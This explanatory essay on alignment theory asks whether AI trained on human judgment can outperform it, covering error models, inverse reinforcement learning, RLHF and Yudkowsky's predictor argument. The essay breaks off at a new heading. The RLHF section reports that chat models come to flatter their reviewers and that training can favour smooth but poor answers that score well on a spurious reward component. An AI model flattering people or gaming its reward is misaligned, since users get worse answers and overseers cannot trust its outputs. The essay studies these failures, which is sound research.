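# Whether AI trained on human judgment can exceed it

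## The 2018 claim and the terms it uses

Most current AI systems learn from records of human judgment. Developers train them on text that people wrote, and then usually on answers that experts prepared or ratings that reviewers gave. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether a system trained this way can judge better than the people it learned from. In 2018, contributors to a series of essays on "value learning" on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, argued that an AI learning from human behavior can at best match people unless it also has an explicit account of the mistakes people make.

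### How a system learns from people

A developer who wants to turn a hospital's large archive of doctors' diagnoses into a diagnostic system would probably start from a language model. This is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to give a little more probability to the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 70 percent of doctors would write "angina" after a certain case history, the best possible predictor gives "angina" a probability of 70 percent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this first stage pre-training and describes it as weeks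 or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer might take ten thousand cases, each with a label (here, a doctor's diagnosis), and train the model to produce the label. Pre-training on human text and fine-tuning on human labels are both forms of imitation, which means training a model to produce what a person would produce in the same situation.

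In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the answers that score well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is based on which outputs reviewers prefer. The score can also come from checking the result, which is called an outcome reward. Bengio and colleagues report that developers use such verifiable rewards for tasks that need factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. For the hospital, a biopsy result could provide the check.

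In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behavior and infers the goal that would explain it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) note that researchers often prefer inferring a goal to copying behavior when a system must outperform people, because the system can then find better ways to pursue the goal. But to infer the goal, the program needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. That assumption is an error model, an explicit account of how people's choices depart from what they want or from the truth.

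The most common error model is "noisy rationality", which assumes that a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a doctor values three treatments at 2, 1 and −2 points, she picks them about 72, 27 and 1 percent of the time. Inverting the formula recovers the values (up to a constant) from the percentages. A system that maximizes the recovered values recommends the first treatment every time, and so does better than the doctor. But suppose she chose the second treatment for 27 percent of patients because they had an allergy that the archive does not record. The system would infer the same values from the same percentages, still recommend the first treatment to everyone, and do worse than she did.

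Imitation, which copies an expert, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's goal, can be the same computation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning a language model on expert responses optimizes the same objective as one form of inverse reinforcement learning. It also recovers from the fine-tuned model a token-by-token reward for use in further training. Any improvement on the expert has to come afterwards, when a system pursues the goal differently than the expert did.

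### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* in 2015, and the Alignment Forum republished it in the 2018 series. He starts from a plan he considers promising: observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and act to make the world better by those preferences. To isolate the difficulty in this plan, he assumes unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version because it removes limits on data and computing power, but he still considered it wide open.

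For a doctor, the table has a row for every patient she could see under every condition she could see them in. One row holds her diagnosis of a patient at nine in the morning, and another holds her diagnosis of the same patient at the end of a fourteen-hour night shift, when she misses the sepsis. The most accurate model of the table misses it too, because it reproduces her errors along with her correct diagnoses. Christiano writes that a perfect model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther."

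Machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but that standard doesn't help past this point. To do better than the doctor, a system must differ from the table in some rows. In Christiano's account, the error model determines which rows by specifying which parts of the person's behavior to throw out, which is why he calls it "the main affair."

Mindermann and Armstrong's notation makes the step exact. Let R be the doctor's reward function, meaning what she wants. Let p be her planner, the procedure that turns her goals into behavior, including her biases and fatigue. Her behavior, the lookup table, is then π = p(R). An imitator reproduces π. A system that improves on her keeps R but replaces p with a better planner p*, so its behavior is p*(R). All of the gain comes from the difference between p* and p, so whoever builds the system has to separate p from R. Mindermann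 and Armstrong prove that π alone is not enough to do this.

Suppose the doctor treats very old patients less aggressively than younger ones. The rows of the table are the same whether this comes from prejudice about age or from her conclusion that frail patients fare worse after surgery, an outcome she wants to avoid. A better system should drop the habit in the first case, because it belongs to p, and keep it in the second, because it reflects her goals.

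Christiano argues that ordinary training gives no signal for learning the error model from data, because the reward for accurate prediction is the same whether the predicted behavior is wise or foolish. Writing the error model by hand seems to him no easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. The error models in use in 2015 were simple, such as random noise around good choices, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Even a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing might be "reproductive success", which would not help the hospital.

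He did expect ordinary progress in AI to yield systems that predict people well and emulate experts. He also allowed that inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow domains, where a simple error model is roughly right, and gave driving from one point to another as an example. He doubted it would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. In medicine, reading a scan for a fracture resembles the driving case, while deciding how hard to treat a dying patient is closer to the broader tasks.

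The argument is also limited to what the lookup table holds, which is only what a person would do. This limit matters for every later objection to the argument. The hospital's archive may also hold biopsy results and deaths, and a system trained on those has information that no table of the doctor's behavior contains.

### Shah's definition and the competitiveness premise

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, assembled the 2018 series and used Christiano's essay to argue against ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines this proposal as learning, from human behavior, an explicit utility function for an AI to maximize. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. This one is supposed to capture what humans care about, so that a system that optimizes it more capably than people can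 will make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah contrasts this with the large share of inverse reinforcement learning research that aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance.

Shah asked only whether the proposal could *define* the right behavior, so he allowed infinite computing power and the ability to put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories if necessary, and record what they do. He still expected the proposal to fail, and said at the start that he thought it was probably the wrong thing to aim for.

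*Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) recaps the argument that a system that learns only from human behavior can outperform people only if it identifies and corrects for their mistakes. Inferring the utility function and the mistake model (the paper's term for an error model) together, then discarding the mistake model and optimizing the utility function, cannot work without further assumptions. One could instead specify a particular mistake model, but people are complicated enough that any such model would be wrong.

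The term "error model" is less clear than it sounds in the recap. In the comments under Shah's definition, a reader proposed that the AI first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, and learn the utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this too contains a mistake model, in which people may err in anything they do except in what they say about how they want their lives to go. On this broad reading, any rule that trusts some human behavior over other behavior is an error model. That includes trusting the doctor's morning diagnosis over her night-shift one, as well as amplification and debate, two proposals for improving people's judgments by giving them AI help. The 2018 claim is then very hard to refute, but it also rules out very little. On the narrow reading, where an error model is a detailed psychological account of human bias, the claim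 is substantive and evidence can count against it.

Shah cares about this limit for an economic reason. If safe methods do not exceed human performance, people will probably use unsafe techniques that do. Without this premise, the 2018 claim would describe only a modest technical limit. A system that does only what a competent doctor would do is roughly as safe as the doctor, and a hospital could settle for it. But if a rival vendor trains its system on a recorded outcome, such as length of stay, and beats the first system on that measure, the hospital has a reason to switch, even though the rival system may have learned to discharge patients too early.

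Developers have gone beyond training AI to copy people. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after the first stage, including reinforcement learning, and from using more computing power when the models run. This supports the half of the premise about incentives, but it doesn't show whether the methods developers adopted are unsafe.

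### Two senses of exceeding people

A system can exceed a doctor by being faster, cheaper or broader, or by judging the same case better. Imitation allows the first, because a copy of a doctor could work without rest and at lower cost, and nothing in Christiano's argument rules this out. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. One of the cheapest cost about $0.02 a case and scored within 5 percent of the best, while the researchers estimated that a panel of two specialists costs $2 to $40 a case.

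A model can outperform individual experts by covering more fields than they do, which is easy to mistake for better judgment. For example, a model that imitates a cardiologist on heart cases and a neurologist on strokes will outperform both on a mixed set of patients, without judging any case better than the right specialist would.

The disputed sense of "exceed" is better judgment on the same question, and some recent results appear to show it. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 76 real emergency-room cases. At triage, where information is scarcest, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the physicians. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the model.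 Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases.

These results show that AI can diagnose better than practising doctors, but they don't show how it came to do so, which is what the 2018 claim is about. OpenAI trained o1 to predict text that included far more medicine than any one physician has read, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its advantage could come from the breadth of that text, from training on checked results, or from something in imitation itself.

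Ground truth means the correct answer, established by something other than the judgment being tested, and in medicine it is often hard to obtain. Bassett and colleagues used the consensus of two specialists instead. By that standard, all ten models scored higher than the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded. The researchers then gave the 20 cases where models and specialists disagreed most to more senior panels, who could see both sets of answers. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when judged against the senior panels' diagnoses. Twenty hand-picked cases are weak evidence about the models, but they show that a panel of experts can be a poor substitute for the truth in the cases where a better judge would disagree with it.

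There are three positions on the claim. Christiano and Shah hold that a system needs a model of human error to judge better than its teachers. Others answer that predicting human text is harder than writing it, so training on prediction need not stop at human level. A third group holds that improvement comes from checking results, with or without a theory of human error. The three groups disagree about whether individual errors cancel out when a model learns from many people, whether a capable model copies its supervisor's errors, whether self-critique and debate add anything, and what "better" could mean where there is no ground truth.

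## The case that exceeding people requires a model of their errors

The strongest support for the 2018 claim is Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that a record of what a doctor does can't show which of her choices were mistakes. Identifying the mistakes also requires an assumption about how people go wrong. The remaining practical questions are how accurate that assumption has to be and whether a system can learn it without anyone writing it down.

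### One behavior, three explanations

Suppose a doctor can operate on a certain kind of heart patient or prescribe drugs, and she always operates. In Mindermann and Armstrong's notation, an explanation of her behavior is a pair of a reward R and a planner p, and it fits if p(R) equals what she does. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for operating | Reward for drugs | How she chooses | What a perfect planner would do with this reward |
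|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Operate |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Prescribe drugs |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Operates whatever the reward | Either |

All three predict her behavior perfectly, so we can't use the record to choose between them. They differ only in the last column, which is the one that matters for a system meant to improve on her. If she is rational, the system copies her. If she is anti-rational, it does the opposite, and if she is indifferent, it has no goal to pursue.

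Any other reward function would fit too, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and chooses to operate. Watching her treat other patients doesn't help, since the same three explanations can be built for any pattern of choices. Mindermann and Armstrong's result holds even if the system knows what she would do in every situation, which amounts to having Christiano's lookup table.

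They also quantify the possible loss, using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible. If rewards run from −1 to 1, a system that always operates could score 2 points per patient less than it would with the better treatment, because operating might be worth −1 and drugs 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other strategy has a lower limit.

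### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't reliably rule out strange explanations, such as that a doctor is trying to harm her patients and fails every time. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the strange explanations are about as simple as the true one, even though the one about the doctor sounds needlessly complicated.

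Whatever the true explanation is, running its planner on its reward gives the person's behavior, so a program for the true explanation needs only one more instruction to become a program for that behavior. Another short instruction turns that program into the indifferent explanation ("ignore the reward and do this") or the rational one ("the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else"). These empty explanations are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the true one. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner gives an explanation with the opposite goal.

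Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the empty ones, because it has to say how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A true account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this conjecture with arguments but don't prove it. Even without it, a goal and its opposite tie on simplicity, so simplicity can't be used to identify the right reward.

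The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. That exception is of little help, because designing such a language requires already knowing the true explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the behavior itself.

Looking inside the planner might help identify what a person wants. In the paper's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is winning. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but an observer could inspect the program that makes her decision to see whether it uses the cards or his confidence. A human player's program is in her brain,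 and the observer would still need to know what its parts represent.

### Predicting a smoker

In practice, researchers assume something about how people choose, and the assumption is usually too simple. A model built on it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the true process. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) show how such a model can predict behavior well while getting people's values wrong.

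Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. An observer could imagine Bob in thousands of situations, with cheaper cigarettes, more expensive cigarettes or a sick parent, and correctly predict that he smokes in nearly all of them. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both lead to these predictions, so more scenarios of the same kind don't help distinguish them. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss Bob's values even with unlimited data from random scenarios. People can tell the theories apart because they know something about addiction, but that knowledge is hard to write as a formal assumption.

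More data alone would not solve this problem. A hospital system that inferred Bob's preferences directly from his behavior might offer him a cigarette break after surgery. Steinhardt and Evans argue that withholding the offer would not be paternalism, because it would follow Bob's own values.

They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, which costs her 1 point of effort, and who puts it off until the last possible day. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and pleasures. It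 never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Training that rewards only prediction can select a model that is wrong about a person's values. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model that represents her as enjoying boring work predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that is right about her goal but slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could score lower.

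### The formula that treats mistakes as noise

The usual error model is the noisy rationality described earlier. For a choice between two options worth r_A and r_B, it becomes

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B)))

where b, the rationality parameter, is a number that sets how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose A is worth one point more than B. With b = 1, people choose A 73 percent of the time. With b = 3, they choose it 95 percent of the time, and with b = 0 they toss a coin.

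To infer rewards, a system solves the formula for the difference in reward: r_A − r_B = ln(P/(1 − P))/b. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the difference is 1 point when b = 1 and a third of a point when b = 3. Changing b changes the size of the difference, but A still has the higher reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same formula as its error model. Reviewers compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each output a score, so that the formula predicts the reviewers' choices. Then they train the language model to score well while keeping it close to a reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the modern method grew out of several papers, including a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning rewards from preferences and a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions.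 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically treat b as a constant, as if every reviewer were equally reliable on every question.

The formula therefore treats all mistakes as random error, which varies between people or occasions and averages out. It can't represent shared error, a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Suppose 75 out of 100 reviewers prefer a wrong answer to the right one. The formula puts the wrong answer ahead by 1.10 points when b = 1 and by 0.37 when b = 3, and no positive value of b puts the right answer ahead. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah said that to keep the true reward, the noise model would have to treat people as tossing a coin whenever they face a certain situation and getting tails every time. A reward under which people wanted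 the mistake fits the data more easily.

Further training can make this worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part q and a spurious part s, which reviewers reward but which doesn't make an answer better: r = αq + (1 − α)s. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ lets the model move further from its starting point. With α = 0.5, a careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.45, while a smooth but poor answer with q = 0.3 and s = 1 gets 0.65. If the two answers start equally likely, the poor one's probability rises to 55 percent when λ = 1 and to 98 percent when λ = 0.05.

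Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives examples of how reviewers' mistakes could enter the reward. Reviewers who don't know the facts may prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Someone with an addiction may reward the reply that feeds it and mark down the reply that would help them quit. One known effect of treating such errors as noise is that chat models flatter their reviewers.

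### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

If any error model that researchers write by hand will be wrong, they could try to learn one from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people whose true goals they knew. Each person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. Of the five biased kinds, two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed and one was underconfident. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve.

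A neural network served as the planner, taking a grid and a set of rewards and producing moves. The researchers adjusted the network and their estimates of the rewards until the two together reproduced the recorded behavior. To score the result, they computed the best moves for the estimated rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward those moves earned.

The method needed extra assumptions. Shah and his colleagues first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar grids. This did not rule out the anti-rational explanation, and with this assumption alone the method earned about nothing (between −4 and 3 percent on average). They then tried two ways to rule out that explanation. In one, they assumed that people are close to optimal and trained the network to plan perfectly before showing it any human-like behavior. In the other, they gave the method the true rewards for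 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, so that it could learn the biases from those and apply them to the rest.

With these additions, the method worked fairly well. It earned 85 to 86 percent of the maximum when it assumed that people are close to optimal, and 89.5 percent when it was given some of the rewards. The same network earned 80 percent when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67 percent when trained to assume perfect choice. Assuming that some rewards are known can be realistic. Filan mentioned that economists can pay people in lottery tickets, where two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one.

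Shah and his colleagues were less impressed than these averages suggest, because the network planned poorly. When the person being watched was perfect, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 percent and the learned planners about 87. They concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their appendix supports a milder conclusion, since the exact algorithm, which assumed a fixed and nearly rational planner, averaged only 72 percent across all twelve kinds of people. The more serious limit is that every person in the study was a program on a small grid. In 2020 Shah told Filan he was "not at all convinced" that the method would matter for aligning advanced AI.

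### How wrong the error model can be

One reply to Christiano is that an error model can be wrong and still be good enough. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* allows for this if the model is "not too misspecified". Whether the reply succeeds depends on how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the error model becomes less accurate.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. However closely the assumed model must match the real person, some possible person matches it that closely and still leads to a badly wrong inferred reward, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed model only at the exact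 actions that appear in the data. Hong and her colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, if changing the reward in one direction makes an option less attractive, changing it further in that direction can't make the option more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her switch. Under this condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, and the paper gives an example.

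Their experiments fit the encouraging result. In grid worlds and in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held for several simulated biases and for real data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. However, in each experiment the system had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the location of the pad, and the researchers supplied the rest of the reward. Christiano had already allowed that a simple error model could work for such narrow tasks.

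Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and her colleagues used the distance between the numbers that define two rewards. Suppose operating is worth 0.01 in one reward and −0.01 in the other, and drugs are worth 0 in both. The rewards are almost identical by that measure, but a system that maximizes the first will operate and a system that maximizes the second will prescribe drugs. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all possible behaviors in the same order. Using this distance, they find that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. Their measure suits this question better, because a system that plans better than people acts on the ranking. They also point out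 that Hong and her colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

Their own result covers many ways a model can be wrong, including some that no real person may show. Nobody has yet measured how far actual human biases, in a task like running a hospital, shift the inferred reward. The "good enough" reply needs that measurement, because Skalse and Abate assume in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no model of human behavior will ever be free of error.

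Another way to handle a wrong reward is to optimize it less hard. *Future directions* mentions quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This lowers the chance of picking an action that scores well only because the reward is wrong. It also gives up some of the improvement over people that inferring a reward was meant to achieve.

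### Correcting biased reviewers

Horter and colleagues tested a simple error model inside reinforcement learning from human feedback. They let b, which sets how much a comparison counts, vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability that the reviewer's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and b moves toward 0 when that probability is high and toward 1 when it is low.

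The experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information). Each question was paired with the right answer and the answer the bias would produce. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was then trained on the choices of simulated reviewers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the right answer on 42.4 percent of test questions. After training, it did so on about 1.7 percent with any fixed b and 67.6 percent with a varying b.

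The formula explains both results. If b is the same for every vote, three votes beat one whatever the value of b. But if the judge gives each of the three biased votes a b of 0.1 and the correct vote a b of 0.9, the biased votes add up to 0.3 and the correct vote wins.

This directly demonstrates what Christiano and Shah had in mind, since the trained model did much better than the reviewers it learned from and the error model made the difference. The gain depended on how well the judge could spot each bias, though. For the 21 types of bias it spotted more than 85 percent of the time, the right-answer rate rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed b. For the four types where it did little better than chance, the rate rose by a point at most. The researchers also needed some ground truth. They used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find where the judge had things backwards, and chose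 the settings for b on questions whose answers they knew. Real reviewers might also make mistakes that psychologists haven't named. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose badly.

### The prior that people share

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people work out each other's goals all the time and often agree. A reader commenting under *Future directions* questioned whether they really do. The reader imagined one owner who runs a business to maximize profit and another who wants losses but pursues them anti-rationally, and so makes the same decisions. The reader couldn't tell the two apart and saw no relevant difference. There is none while each owner runs her own business.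 The difference matters in the case considered here, where someone else takes over and does the job better, because a better manager would make money for the first owner and lose it for the second.

Shah replied that he would not believe in the anti-rational owner, because he strongly expects, before seeing any evidence, that people pursue what they want. He suggested that people may be born with this expectation. Another suggestion in the thread was that people understand others by simulating them with a similar brain, which would explain why they find it harder to read someone whose brain works unusually. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly conclude from their theorem that, since observers agree, they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough.

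This makes the requirement in the 2018 claim easier to meet. A system may not need a complete model of human error if it has the rough prior that people use. In Shah's grids, even the crude assumption that people are close to optimal raised the score from about zero to 85 percent. But people don't all share the same prior. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which of two gambles was the rational choice, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

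A language model trained on human text could acquire this prior because some of that text contains judgments of other people's behavior, although the theorem seems to rule this out since writing is also behavior. Bob's purchases don't show whether he values smoking, but a sentence like "he kept smoking, though he badly wanted to stop" does, and a model has to reproduce the judgments behind such sentences to predict them well. The theorem still applies in one respect, because a developer has to decide to trust what people say about mistakes more than what they do. This is an assumption about human error, but it is much shorter than a list of biases.

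The evidence suggests that models learn a good deal of the prior. Dragan recalls worrying, around 2015, that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards. By 2024, she said, Google's Gemini could infer that the person probably cared about it. In Horter and colleagues' smaller test, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking picked out the more biased of two answers 98 percent of the time. On the larger set, a version of Mistral-7B did so 82 percent of the time, after the correction with labeled examples. The researchers expect a model to recognize a bias more easily than it avoids it, because the training text contains discussions of bias. However, psychologists have described these textbook biases at length, so the results are weaker evidence about mistakes that people haven't noticed.

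Dragan worries that this knowledge doesn't reach the goal that developers train a model to pursue, because they build the reward from reviewers' comparisons instead. Asking the model directly would avoid the reviewers, and she considers that promising, but the answers were unstable when she gave her talk. In one example, a model was asked whether to make people merely believe they were happy if making them truly well off was too costly. It said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked only for a yes or no. A developer who wanted to put the model's view into a reward would have to decide which answer was the mistake.

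## The case that predicting human text does not stop at human level

The second position starts from records that Christiano's lookup table leaves out, such as the test results, match scores and program output in a language model's training text. To predict these records well, a model has to predict how the tests, matches and programs themselves turn out.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that language models such as OpenAI's GPT family learn to predict text, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was answering people who thought that models trained on human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. They reasoned that imitating people takes no ability that people lack.

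Yudkowsky's example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the two primes. One line might read "8051, 83, 97". The author could easily pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. The model predicts the line from left to right, so it has to factor 8051 to predict what comes next. If it can't factor and can predict only that a two-digit prime follows, it gives each of the 21 two-digit primes the same probability, and its loss on that number is −log(1/21), or about 3. If it can factor, the loss is close to 0. Training therefore rewards learning to factor, although the author never had to. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to learn to factor the products of large primes.

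Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in one quick pass. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. He compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your errors and can play you without being as error-prone as you are.

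In the hospital's archive, the argument is strongest for biopsy results, because a model has to diagnose well to predict them well. It is weaker for the doctor's diagnoses. To predict that she will miss the sepsis after fourteen hours on shift, a model has to represent how tired she is and how faint the signs are, but it doesn't have to work out that the patient has sepsis.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, accepted in a comment under the post that predicting internet text is not capped at human level. But he disputed the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", from which Yudkowsky had inferred that GPTs were unlikely to think as people do. Brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything observable, so doing the human task perfectly is about as hard as doing the GPT task perfectly.

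Kulveit concluded that one can compare the difficulty of predicting text and of living as a person only at stated levels of performance, and that neither is then clearly harder. People would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, while GPT-4 would not process visual input well enough to live as a person. In his view, GPTs differ from people in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits.

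Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the argument that imitation can't produce abilities people lack. In a later exchange he endorsed a reader's restatement, that the task rewards improvement beyond human ability just as chess and computing digits of pi do. In this form the claim is true, and Kulveit doesn't dispute it, but we can't infer from it how far any particular model will get.

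Another commenter doubted that training would improve a model much on very hard text, because there is so much easier text to learn from. The loss function supports this. If one token in ten million were a factor of the kind in Yudkowsky's list, learning to predict those tokens perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.0000003. An improvement of 0.001 on every token would lower it by more than 3,000 times as much. Training would therefore push a model past human level mainly in skills that improve prediction across a great deal of text.

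The comparison with brains also counters the idea that a model trained to predict can't really reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but that a person doing a sum is adding, not thinking about the teacher's next word.

### What a predictor can compute and what it writes

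Yudkowsky's argument is about what a model must be able to compute, not what it writes. The actress makes your errors while playing you, even if she could avoid them. If a hospital asked a perfect predictor to continue the tired doctor's notes, the notes would miss the patient's sepsis as the doctor would have, even if the model could have diagnosed it. Christiano's limit therefore still applies to a model's output when it predicts a fallible author.

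A model usually doesn't know who wrote the text in front of it, so its prediction is an average over possible authors:

P(next text | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(next text | context, author)

Suppose general doctors wrote 90 percent of the notes in the archive and recognize early sepsis 30 percent of the time, while specialists wrote the other 10 percent and recognize it 90 percent of the time. Given an unsigned note about such a patient, the model writes "sepsis" with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 36 percent. If the note carries a specialist's signature, the probability is 90 percent. The model's medical knowledge is the same in both cases, and only its estimate of the author differs. (Lowering the temperature is a different method, which works more like a majority vote among the authors.)

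Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed this effect in chess. He trained two small language models to predict the next character in move lists from 16 million human games on Lichess, without giving them the rules. To test whether the models estimated players' skill, he trained a simple classifier to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, based on the larger model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. The classifier was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for one trained on a network with random weights.

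Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference between the averages gave him a "skill vector" that he could add to the model's activations, to raise its estimate of the players' skill, or subtract, to lower it. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. These are its win rates in percent, with a draw counted as half a win:

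| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Random moves look like the work of weak players, and Karvonen's classifier labeled 99.4 percent of games containing them as low-skill. The unchanged model apparently predicted weak players' moves and so played badly, although it could play much better. However, the average player in the training games had a rating of 1690, which Karvonen puts above the model's own level, so the experiment doesn't show a predictor surpassing the people it learned from.

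The same effect could make one mistake lead to more. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described ChatGPT writing that a queen had been captured in a chess game when it had not, then treating the error as true and drifting into nonsense. A blunder in the record is also evidence of a weak author, and a model that takes this into account will predict more blunders. In a hospital, a carelessly written case note might therefore lead to a careless diagnosis.

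### Asking for a better author than any in the data

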